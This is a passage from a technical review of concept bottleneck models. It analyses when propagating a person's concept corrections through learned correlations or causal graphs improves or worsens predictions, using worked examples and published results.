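
$$G = I(c_i; c_j \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(c_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(c_j \mid x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{c_i}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c_j \mid x, c_i)\,\|\,q(c_j \mid x, c_i)\big).$$

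The mutual information $I(c_i; c_j \mid x)$ measures how much one concept reveals about the other once the image is known. It depends on the true data distribution, not on the model, and it is never negative.

The first KL term is the error in the model's original prediction, which an update could remove. A network that revises concepts can reduce this error just by recalibrating bad probabilities, as the realignment network may do.

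The last term is the error in the updated prediction. It includes error from associations that no longer hold and from real associations that the model applies too strongly or too weakly.

Propagation increases the expected loss when the last term, the error in the updated predictions, is larger than the other two terms combined. If the updated predictions are exactly right, this error is zero and propagation cannot increase the expected loss. In a standard CBM, the update changes nothing, so the three terms cancel and the gain is zero.

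### A correlation that weakens in use

Suppose half the birds in the training data have a yellow breast, half have a yellow belly, and the two concepts agree for 90% of birds. A photograph taken from behind shows neither part, so the model gives each concept a probability of 0.5, and the log loss for the belly is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. A birdwatcher who glimpsed the breast then reports its colour, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the belly is the same colour.

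If the two concepts still agree for 90% of birds where people use the model, the expected loss falls to

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.325.$$

If they are independent there, the belly matches the breast only half the time, and the loss rises to

$$-0.5 \ln 0.9 - 0.5 \ln 0.1 = 1.204.$$

In the formula for $G$, the first case has a mutual information of 0.368 and no errors. The second has no mutual information and an error of 0.511 in the updated prediction. So the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit.

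Propagation helps as much as it hurts when the concepts agree for about 73% of birds. The table shows how this threshold depends on the agreement the model learned in training.

| Agreement in training | Loss if it still holds | Loss if the concepts are independent | Break-even agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.780 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.916 | 66% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 1.204 | 73% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 2.308 | 85% |

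The more strongly two concepts are associated in training, the more often they must agree in use for propagating a correction between them to help as much as it hurts, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Propagation lowers accuracy only if the concepts agree for fewer than half of the birds, because without the birdwatcher's answer the model can only guess the belly. If they agree for between 50% and 73% of birds, the model is right more often than before but much too confident. At 60% agreement, for example, the updated prediction is wrong for 40% of birds, but because the model gives it a probability of 0.9, an uncertainty-based policy gives checking the belly low priority.

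A real correlation can also do harm if the update is too strong. In the earlier SCBM example, a person's answer should have raised a related concept's probability from 0.44 to 0.52, but the confidence-region rule raised it to 0.84. If the model's distribution is correct, the expected loss after that answer is 0.692 with the Bayesian update, 0.705 with no update and 0.970 with the confidence region. Accuracy still improves from 48% to 52%, because the prediction changes from absent to present and the concept is now more likely to be present.

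### Harm without any change in the data

The photograph from behind is a favourable case because the model had no correct prediction to spoil. For a typical CUB photograph, the model initially gets about 106 of the 112 concepts right. If the updates fix three of the six wrong concepts, they still reduce overall accuracy if they break more than three (under 3%) of the 106 right ones.

The early dip in Marcou and colleagues' results on AwA2 fits this picture. They measured concept predictions by ROC-AUC, the chance that an image with a concept gets a higher score for it than an image without it. Before any correction, the SCBM scored 99.2% on the complete dataset and the residual SCBM 99.0%. The predictions had so little room to improve that almost any sizeable update is likely to make them worse overall.

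The dip is direct evidence about propagation, but it does not involve a spurious correlation, because the test images show the same 50 kinds of animal as the training images. Every simulated answer was also correct, so either the updates were wrong or the dip comes from the scoring. The percentile rule can give a corrected rare concept a low score, so an image that has the concept may rank below images that only appear to have it. Marcou and colleagues mention the dip only for models that propagate, which makes the updates the more likely cause.

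### Studies of correlated concepts and shifted data

Correlated concepts can cause errors even before anyone makes a correction. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) found in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* that a model is more likely to confuse concepts that are highly correlated. For example, if nearly every bird with a yellow breast also has a yellow belly, a model can predict both concepts by detecting yellow anywhere on the bird.

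Suppose such a network is given an image of a bird with a yellow breast and a white belly. It predicts yellow for both parts, and a person corrects the belly. If the model propagates the correction, it also lowers the probability of a yellow breast, even though that prediction was right. Propagation does the most damage on birds whose breast and belly differ in color, which are the birds that most need separate predictions for the two parts.

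Heidemann and colleagues' finding is about how models learn concepts, so it is only indirectly relevant to propagation. They also report promising first results from changing the weights in the training loss. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* found that leading concept models learn unstable representations that fail to capture how concepts relate. This is a reason to check learned relations before using them to change predictions.

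Xu and colleagues tested the ECBM on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background in training and a different one in testing. The ECBM identified 58.4% of the birds, compared with 51.8% for the best CBM and 37.3% for an ordinary network. Xu and colleagues conclude that their model is more robust to spurious correlations.

The result is weak evidence about propagation because the test involved no concept corrections. It also broke only the correlation between species and background, and left the relations between concepts unchanged. A cardinal in front of a new background still has its usual features, so learned relations between those features should still help. The size of the ECBM's advantage is also uncertain, because Xu and colleagues took the CBM figures from Koh and colleagues' paper instead of training those models in their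 own setup.

*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applied corrections on TravelingBirds. A label predictor built from small decision trees needed 7 corrections to match the accuracy that a linear one reached with 30. This is a large reduction, but it comes from a better label predictor and a better choice of concepts to correct.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* reported that CEMs respond poorly to corrections on unfamiliar inputs. This happens because information from the unfamiliar image remains in the concept vectors after a correction. It does not depend on propagation, since a CEM leaves the other concepts unchanged. A per-image SCBM might have a related problem because it computes its covariance matrix from the unfamiliar image. A global matrix would avoid this but still apply the training correlations to the new data.

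A test in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* comes closer by reversing a correlation. The models had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green in testing. All the models learned the false association with colour, and correcting the colour did not help any of them. Correcting the number helped most in a model with a causal graph, which reached about 90% accuracy. However, the reversed correlation was between a concept and the label, so the test shows how the label predictor uses concepts, not how correcting one concept affects others.

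Researchers could test this directly by reversing the correlation between two concepts in the test data, running the same trained model with and without propagation, and counting how many other concepts each correction fixed or broke. The synthetic data of Vandenhirtz and colleagues would suit this well. They generated the concepts from a covariance matrix they chose, so researchers could train the models with one matrix and test them with another.

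### One wrong correction

Even if every learned correlation holds, a person's wrong answer can spread. Suppose both concepts in the SCBM example, whose logits have a covariance of 0.8, are absent. The model predicts both correctly, giving them probabilities of 0.38 and 0.43 at the mean, but a person wrongly confirms the first.

The second probability then rises to 0.85. One mistake therefore makes two concepts wrong, where a standard CBM would have only one wrong. Four other concepts with the same mean as the second, and the same covariance with the first, would also become wrong.

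The correction also reduces the variance of the second logit, whether the answer is right or wrong. At 0.85, the second concept moves down the list of concepts to check, so the person may never find the mistake.

A later correct answer can undo part of the damage. Suppose a third concept has the same mean and variance as the second, and a covariance of 0.8 with each of the others. The slip raises the third concept's probability to 0.85 as well. If the person then correctly rules out the second concept, the two answers together conflict with the learned correlation, and the confidence-region rule moves the first logit up by about 1.3 and the second down by about 0.6. The third probability falls back to 0.50, which is still above the original 0.43 but removes most of the error.

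### How reliable the person has to be

Mistakes by the person and changes in the correlation compound each other. Suppose the person is right with probability $r$, the two concepts agree with probability $s$, and the person's mistakes are random. The reported value then matches the other concept with probability

$$rs + (1-r)(1-s).$$

The table gives the expected log loss in the breast-and-belly example, for a model that learned 90% agreement. Without propagation, the loss is 0.693.

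| Agreement in use | Person always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.501 | 0.677 |
| 80% | 0.545 | 0.677 | 0.808 |
| 70% | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.940 |

If the correlation is intact, propagation still helps as long as the person is right at least 79% of the time. That threshold rises to 89% if agreement has fallen to 80%.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured how imperfect answers affect accuracy in classifying their synthetic robots. In one version of the task, a CBM classified 83.9% of robots correctly without help. Correcting up to one concept per robot raised this to 95.2% with perfect answers, 89.8% with an expert's answers and 84.7% with a large language model's answers. Correcting up to three concepts raised accuracy further with perfect answers, but accuracy with the expert's answers was 89.0%, no better than when correcting up to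 one.

A standard CBM does not propagate corrections, so these losses come from the wrong answers alone. Propagation could increase the losses on data with strongly related concepts.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that when models scored higher on its measure of how faithfully they represent concepts, their label predictions improved more after correct interventions and worsened more after incorrect ones. The same trade-off applies to propagation in an SCBM, because the conditioning formula is the same for correct and incorrect interventions, and larger covariances increase the influence of both.

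### Allowing for mistakes in the answer

A model can treat the person's answer as evidence instead of fact. If $a$ is the reported value of concept $i$, and the person is right with probability $r$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c_j \mid x, a) = w\,p(c_j \mid x, c_i{=}a) + (1-w)\,p(c_j \mid x, c_i{\neq}a),$$

$$w = \frac{r\,p(c_i{=}a \mid x)}{r\,p(c_i{=}a \mid x) + (1-r)\,p(c_i{\neq}a \mid x)}.$$

The weight $w$ is the probability that the answer is right, given both the person's reliability and the model's own prediction.

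The model gave the bird in the first section a 0.40 probability of having a yellow breast. If a person who is right 90% of the time confirms that it does, $w$ is 0.86, and the probability of a yellow belly rises to 0.76 instead of 0.875. Allowing for mistakes makes little difference here because the answer was not surprising.

Allowing for the person's mistakes makes a large difference when the model is confident. In the example where the model gave a yellow breast a probability of only 0.02, confirming it raised the belly's probability to 0.75. If the person is right 90% of the time, $w$ is only 0.16 and the belly's probability rises to 0.12. If the person is right 99% of the time, it rises to 0.50.

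A surprising answer may be a slip or the correction the model needs. The formula can distinguish the two only if the model's 0.02 is well calibrated. If the model is often confidently wrong, this defence discards the most valuable corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that people are not always right and leave the problem to future research.

### Sparse dependencies

The SCBM's penalty on the precision matrix encourages fewer links between concepts, which gives an error fewer ways to spread. Marcou and colleagues say the penalty reduces overfitting to spurious dependencies.

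Vandenhirtz and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on CUB, using five seeds and making up to 20 corrections in order of uncertainty. The strength made little difference, except that the per-image version overfitted slightly without any penalty. This is weak evidence about spurious correlations, because the concepts are related in the same way in the CUB training and test images.

The penalty can remove weak links that arise by chance in a small dataset. It is much less likely to remove a strong correlation, even one that would mislead elsewhere, because using the correlation lowers the training loss. For two logits with variances of 1, a covariance of 0.8 and the means from the SCBM example, modelling the link lowers the concept loss by about 0.009. In Marcou and colleagues' version of the penalty, which averages over all pairs of variables, the same link increases the penalty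 by about 0.0003 in a model with 112 concepts and 20 residual variables, so training would keep the link.

### Bounded and weaker updates

Vandenhirtz and colleagues limit each shift because a very large one would override the model's original predictions for the other concepts. In the wrong-correction example, the shift allowed by the confidence region raises the second logit by 2.06. A rule that set the first concept's probability to 0.999 would raise it by 5.93, leaving much more for a later correct answer to undo.

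The limit applies equally to real and spurious correlations, so it reduces the harm without preventing it. On CUB, wider confidence regions worked slightly better than narrow ones. This is expected when the correlations hold and the simulated person makes no mistakes, because the limit can then only hold back correct updates. The experiment therefore does not measure how well the limit protects against spurious correlations or wrong corrections.

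A model could also weaken its updates deliberately. In the breast-and-belly example, suppose it raised the probability of a match to 0.75 instead of 0.90:

| Updated probability of a match | Gain if agreement is still 90% | Added loss if the concepts are independent | Break-even agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 0.296 | 0.144 | 63% |

The weaker update keeps 80% of the gain and removes 72% of the harm. Weakening updates looks like a sensible default when people use a model on data that may differ from its training data. Developers don't need to know which correlations are spurious, and they could choose the strength using a small annotated sample from the new setting.

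### Editing the covariance

Someone who knows that a correlation is spurious could remove it by editing an SCBM's covariance matrix. This is easier with a global matrix, since one edit covers every image, but 112 concepts give 6,216 pairs to inspect.

Changing a single entry can also make the covariance matrix invalid. Suppose the logits for breast, belly and throat each have a variance of 1, and each pair has a covariance of 0.8. If an expert sets the covariance between belly and throat to zero, the sum "belly + throat − 1.4 × breast" would have a variance of −0.52, which is impossible. Belly and throat cannot be uncorrelated when both are this strongly correlated with breast.

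If the covariances were 0.6, the edit would be valid, and correcting the belly alone would no longer affect the throat, as intended. But if the person had also corrected the breast, raising the belly's logit by 1 would lower the throat's by 0.56. The yellow belly would help explain the yellow breast, so less yellow on the throat would be needed to account for it. To isolate the belly, the expert would also have to remove its link to the breast.

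Retraining is a more thorough solution. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, argue that correcting single images cannot fix a shortcut the model has learned from biased data. Experts first remove unwanted concepts. The method then turns their feedback into extra labels for the training examples and retrains the model to rely less on those concepts. It clearly outperformed earlier retraining methods on benchmarks with known spurious correlations. It targets the concepts a model uses to predict the label, so a similar method for links between concepts would need its own test.

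### Asking the person to approve changes

Software could also show the proposed changes and apply only those the person accepts. This works for both kinds of error and does not require anyone to know in advance which correlations are spurious. The radiologist on the recovery ward could confirm the drain, see that the model now predicts a collapsed lung, and reject the change after looking at the x-ray.

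A proposed change can also reveal that the person's original answer was wrong. If a birdwatcher wrongly confirms a yellow breast and the software suggests that the belly is yellow too, seeing a clearly white belly gives the birdwatcher a reason to check the breast again. The software should therefore let people withdraw the original answer as well as reject the proposed change. It should also treat each rejection as a new correction, because this limited the damage to the third concept in the SCBM example.

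Approval offers less protection when the person and the model are misled by the same thing. If evening light makes a bird's buff feathers look yellow, someone who misjudges the breast as yellow will probably accept a yellow belly too. People may also accept changes without looking, and experiments with simulated users cannot measure how often they do.

Rejections could also show whether a correlation still holds in a new setting, but only if the software asks about enough propagated predictions. An uncertainty-based policy doesn't, because it stops asking about concepts once the model is confident. Software could instead ask about a random sample of propagated predictions and count how often they are right. With 100 checks, the standard error near the 73% break-even point is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a correlation that has held at 90% from one that has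 disappeared.

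## Limiting updates to causal relations between concepts

Weaker updates and user approval limit the harm from a false association that a model has already learned. Some researchers instead try to keep the model from learning false associations by linking two concepts only if one causes the other. They expect causal relations to hold in more settings than correlations do. In their models, correcting a concept updates its effects but not its causes, whereas an SCBM uses covariance to update both.

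### Reporting a fact and making a change

A person who sets the concept "fever" to present could be reporting that the patient has a fever or imagining that something gave the patient one. Causal theory calls the imagined change an intervention and writes it as $do(\text{fever})$. The CBM literature also uses "intervention" for corrections, in which a person reports a fact.

Suppose half of all patients have an infection that the model has no concept for. Fever and cough each occur with probability 0.9 in infected patients and 0.1 in the others, and neither symptom causes the other. Before anyone examines the patient, the probability of a cough is 0.5. If a doctor reports a fever, the probability of infection rises to 0.9, and the probability of a cough becomes

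$$p(\text{cough} \mid \text{fever}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

If the patient's temperature is high only because someone put them in a sauna, it is no evidence of infection. The probability of infection stays at 0.5, and so does that of a cough:

$$p(\text{cough} \mid do(\text{fever})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

A reported fact about a concept's value is evidence about its causes, its effects, and other effects of the same causes, whereas an imagined change to that value alters only the concept's effects.

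In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues treat a correction as a special case of a causal intervention, one that sets a concept to its true value. Giving a fever to a patient who already has one would not change whether the patient coughs. But the doctor has learned that the patient has a fever, and the best estimate of the probability of a cough is now 0.82. The calculation with $do$ gives 0.5 because it leaves that information out.

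Two concepts can be dependent given the image even when neither causes the other and they share no cause. Suppose a photograph shows a bump on someone's head, which either a hat or a hair bun would produce. If hats and buns occur independently, each with a probability of 0.1, the bump raises each probability to 0.53. Once a person confirms the hat, it explains the bump, and the probability of a bun falls back to 0.1. A causal graph of the concepts has no path between hat and bun, so it can't be used to make this update.

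### Causal Concept Graph Models

In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) arrange the concepts and the label in a directed acyclic graph. An arrow from "smiling" to "high cheekbones" means the model uses the smile to predict the cheekbones. An expert can supply the graph, a causal discovery algorithm can infer it from the concept annotations, or the model can learn it during training.

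To learn a graph, the model keeps a weight for every ordered pair of concepts. The starting weights depend on how uncertain one concept remains once the other is known. Training adjusts the weights, drops links below a threshold, and penalises directed cycles. If a cycle remains after training, the method removes its weakest link.

The model represents each concept by a mixed vector, as a CEM does. A concept with no arrows pointing to it gets its probability directly from the image. Every other concept gets its probability from its parents, the concepts whose arrows point to it:

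$$\hat{p}_i = f_i\big(\{a_{ij}\,\hat{c}_j : j \in \mathrm{parents}(i)\}\big).$$

Here $\hat{c}_j$ is the mixed vector of parent $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the strength of its arrow to concept $i$, and $f_i$ is a small network. When a person corrects a concept, the model recomputes the concept's children, their children, and so on down the graph, but leaves the concept's parents unchanged.

Dominici and colleagues distinguish corrections from $do$-interventions, which can set a concept to a false value and also cut the arrows that point to it. But both kinds of edit change only the concepts downstream of the edited one. If the graph has no arrow between fever and cough, the model would leave cough at 0.5 even when a doctor reports a real fever.

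The graph had little effect on accuracy before correction. On CelebA, the average accuracy over all concepts and the label was 78.2% with a learned graph and 78.4% with one from a discovery algorithm, compared with 79.0% for a CBM and 79.2% for a CEM. On CIFAR-10, the model with a learned graph reached 93.3%, about one percentage point above the CBM and the CEM.

To test corrections, the researchers perturbed the inputs so that the models made more mistakes, then measured accuracy on the concepts and label that nobody had corrected. On CelebA, 7 corrections raised this accuracy by about 15 percentage points in the graph model. The CBM and the CEM needed corrections to all 11 concepts for a similar gain.

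This comparison favours the graph model in two ways. In a CBM or CEM, correcting one concept can improve the label but not the other concepts, which hold down the average until the label is the only variable left. The graph model was also corrected starting with the concepts that had the most descendants, while the others were corrected starting with the concepts they predicted worst. The size of the gain on concepts alone is unclear, because the paper puts it at up to about 25 points but the axis of its CelebA plot ends at about 10.

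For the CelebA label, 3 or 4 corrections in the graph model worked as well as 10 in the CEM or 11 in the CBM. Part of this reduction comes from letting the person skip concepts that the graph shows cannot affect the label, rather than from propagation.

### A wrong graph with the same accuracy

One of the datasets, dSprites, consists of simple drawings that follow rules the researchers set. A heart on the right is always large, for example, so the shape helps to determine the size. The discovery algorithm found the correct graph, but the graph learned in training reversed the arrow from shape to size. It predicted the shape from the size, so correcting the shape could not update the size. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 99.4%, so accuracy alone would not reveal the mistake.

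On CelebA, where nobody knows the true graph, the two methods gave opposite directions for the arrow between "wearing lipstick" and "attractive". With the discovered graph, confirming "wearing lipstick" can change the prediction for "attractive". With the learned graph, a correction to "attractive" can change the prediction for "wearing lipstick", but not the reverse.

Dominici and colleagues reply that their graph describes how the model reasons, not how the world works. A model might validly predict smoking from lung cancer, even though lung cancer does not cause smoking. Training on the same data can produce different graphs, but users can inspect them and choose one that meets their requirements, such as fairness. Where the world is biased, users may even prefer a graph that does not match it.

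This is a good reply if the aim is to understand and control the model. For factual corrections, accepting it removes the main reason to expect fewer spurious updates, since an arrow learned from correlations can be as misleading as a covariance. The smoking example also supports allowing updates against the causal direction. A confirmed cancer is good evidence of smoking, and the model can use that evidence only because its arrow points from cancer to smoking.

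### Graphs meant to match the world

De Felice and colleagues want the arrows in the graph to represent causal relations. Their automated method builds the graph in two steps. A discovery algorithm first finds links in the concept annotations, leaving a link undirected if its direction can't be determined from the data. A large language model, supplied with relevant documents, then chooses a direction for each undirected link or removes it. The method puts each question to the model ten times and uses the most common answer.

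The model predicts the concepts at the top of the graph from the input. Every other concept is a weighted sum of its parents:

$$\hat{c}_i = \sum_{j \in \mathrm{parents}(i)} \theta_{ij}(x)\,\hat{c}_j.$$

A small network computes new weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ for each input. Suppose that for one patient, shortness of breath has a weight of 0.6 on bronchitis and 0.3 on lung disease, and the model predicts 0.2 for bronchitis and 0.1 for lung disease. The prediction for shortness of breath is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.15. If a doctor confirms bronchitis, this prediction rises to 0.63. If the doctor instead confirms shortness of breath, the prediction for bronchitis stays at 0.2, although a breathless patient is more likely to have bronchitis.

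The researchers checked the method on benchmark networks with known graphs. The table shows how many links it got wrong.

| Network | True links | Wrong links after discovery | Wrong links after the language model's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

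The language model helped a great deal on Sachs but not at all on Hailfinder. Both networks are standard published examples, so the model's training data may have included the correct graphs, and a new medical problem could be harder. De Felice and colleagues also report similar label accuracy with the learned and the true graphs, but the dSprites result shows why this is weak evidence that the learned links are right.

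The graph did not reduce accuracy. On a version of Asia with some concepts removed, the model reached 70.8%, compared with 61.8% for the SCBM and under 60% for standard CBMs. A CEM reached 69.7%, so much of this gain probably comes from the extra information that both the CEM and the graph-based model take from the input.

The causal model needed fewer corrections than the other models, including the SCBM, to improve its predictions for concepts further down the graph. De Felice and colleagues credit this partly to the lack of spurious updates. But they corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards and measured accuracy on the variables below. By the time the simulated person corrected an effect, its causes already had their true values. The test therefore could not show what the model loses by never updating a cause from its effect.

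The causal model has a clear advantage when people actually want to imagine a change. In one experiment, a hiring manager judged attractive actors to be better qualified. The researchers fixed the "qualified" concept and measured how much "attractive" still affected the hiring decision. The effect fell to zero in the causal model, but only from 30.9% to 14.8% in the SCBM. Dominici and colleagues also found zero effect in a similar test. Both zero effects follow from the design, because fixing a concept blocks every path that runs through it.

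### Concept graphs in 2026

Chen and Zhao combine a causal graph with a separate prediction from the image. After a correction, their model multiplies two distributions over the concepts and rescales the result:

$$q(c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{image}}(c)^{1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{graph}}(c)^{\alpha}.$$

The image distribution includes the person's answer but leaves the other concepts unchanged. The graph distribution also updates the effects of the corrected concept, but it doesn't use the image. A larger constant $\alpha$ gives the graph distribution more weight. If the image gives an uncorrected concept a probability of 0.2 and the graph gives it 0.8, the combined probability is 0.36 with $\alpha = 0.3$ and 0.75 with $\alpha = 0.9$.

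On ordinary test data, Chen and Zhao's model was at most slightly better than the others, but its lead was large when the researchers turned the test images upside down. In one task, the inputs were pairs of handwritten digits and the label was their sum. Turning the digits upside down cut the accuracy of the digit predictions from over 92% to below 20%. After one correction, the model led the next best by 23 points. On upside-down CelebA faces, it led by 24 points after two corrections.

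These results show that a graph can compensate for a failing image predictor, but not that causal updates are better than evidential ones. The researchers generated the digits so that the second was one more than the first in 80% of cases, with 9 followed by 0. They corrected the first digit before the second. Because the first digit is the cause, reporting its value and setting it give the same update to the second. Turning the images upside down left the relation between the digits intact, and with $\alpha$ at 0.9, the model gave little weight to the unreliable image. The competing models lacked this adjustment.

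Correcting the second digit first would distinguish the two readings. If a person reports a 7, the first digit is a 6 with probability 0.8. A causal intervention on the second digit gives no information about the first, so the model would have to rely on the upside-down image.

Some relations between concepts are true by definition, so they need no causal claim. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), ruling out "animal" also rules out "dog" and every other concept below it in a hierarchy of meanings. If the model places the concepts correctly in the hierarchy, such links should be safer than learned correlations, because a dog is an animal in any dataset.

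*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) trains and measures the causal effects of concepts on a model's output without a hand-made causal graph. It suggests extending this to each concept in a graph. That would show how strongly each arrow affects the model's predictions, but not whether the causal relation it represents holds in the world.

### False links removed and evidence lost

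A causal graph can remove a false link. In the earlier test with coloured digits, the discovery algorithm wrongly linked colour to parity, and the language model then removed the link. This required outside knowledge that colour does not determine whether a number is odd, because the training data alone gave no reason to drop the link.

Data often cannot determine the direction of a link either. In the fever example, three different graphs produce the same frequencies of fever and cough. The table gives the probability of a cough after a doctor reports a fever.

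| Graph | Using the report as evidence | Updating only effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fever causes cough | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Cough causes fever | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Infection causes both | 0.82 | 0.50 |

For a factual correction, 0.82 is right whichever graph is true. Restricting updates to effects makes the answer depend on which graph is chosen, and these data cannot show which is true. Adding concepts can sometimes reveal a causal direction, but hidden causes make this harder. Chen and Zhao assume there are no hidden causes, and De Felice and colleagues leave them to future work. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that causal conclusions depend on the graph and that someone could use a wrong graph to hide a biased system.

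In the chest drain example from the previous section, doctors insert the drain because the lung has collapsed, so the causal arrow runs from the lung to the drain. A method that updates only effects would therefore leave the probability of a collapsed lung unchanged when a human confirms the drain. This prevents false updates on the recovery ward but ignores good evidence in the emergency department. Causal links can also change between settings. The link from collapsed lung to drain is weaker in a hospital that treats more collapsed lungs without a drain.

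De Felice and colleagues do not claim to recover the true equations, but argue that a good approximation and the graph are enough for reliable interventions, though they accept that biased data or background knowledge can reduce reliability. Chen and Zhao point out that experts often know the structure of a graph, and that discovery algorithms can suggest one when they don't. These replies from proponents address how to get a usable graph, but do not explain why a factual correction should leave the causes unchanged.

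Correcting the causes first would reduce the loss, and De Felice and colleagues regard this order as the only one that fits real causal relations. Chen and Zhao also use it, but call it a heuristic that may not be optimal. This order can put the hardest questions first. A doctor can often see a symptom before knowing the disease, and may be using the model to infer the disease from the symptom.

A better approach would be to use the graph to exclude false links, then apply Bayes' rule in both directions along the remaining links. The model could keep $do$ for questions about imagined changes. Chen and Zhao's circuit can already compute both kinds of probability, so they could compare the causal and evidential updates on the same images, correcting the second digit first.
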